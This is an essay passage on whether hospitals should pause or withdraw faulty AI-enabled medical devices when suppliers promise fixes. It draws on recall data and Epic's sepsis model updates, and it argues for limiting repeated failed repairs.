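Good evidence supports the first step of this argument. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 113 recalls of 40 AI-enabled devices and attributed 85 of the recalls (75%) to software, which can at least be rewritten. Updates can also improve a model substantially. Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than the first at every hospital group that compared them. Hospitals that had given up on sepsis alarms altogether in 2021 would have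 missed this improvement.

The same record shows that repair does not always work. Many hospitals kept using Epic's first model for years after the second came out. Companies also have to find the cause of a fault before they can repair it, and they had not yet done so in nearly a quarter of the recalls that Chen and colleagues examined. The model is not always at fault. Ren and colleagues report that problems with how people used the devices were the most frequent trigger for recalls, and new code may not change how a tired doctor responds to an alert. Finally, a repair is itself a software change and can introduce a new fault. The FDA blamed a software change for the 2023 TruDi recall.

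Much of the disagreement disappears if hospitals distinguish a pause from a permanent withdrawal. If the supplier can correct the fault in a week, patients lose one week of the tool's benefit while it is switched off. Fast repair therefore reduces the harm of an early pause, and is a poor reason to leave a suspect tool running. It is a much better argument against permanent withdrawal, which would also deny patients the benefits of a corrected version.

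That argument weakens each time a repair fails. Suppose engineers initially see an 80% chance that a fault is fixable, and each attempt to fix a fixable fault succeeds 70% of the time. The chance that the fault is fixable drops to 55% after one failed attempt, 26% after two, and 10% after three. The 80% and 70% figures are guesses, but a supplier that promises a fourth patch should have to explain what it has learned from the first three. Hospitals could limit the number of failed repairs in the contract, so that the supplier cannot keep a bad tool in use by repeatedly promising updates.
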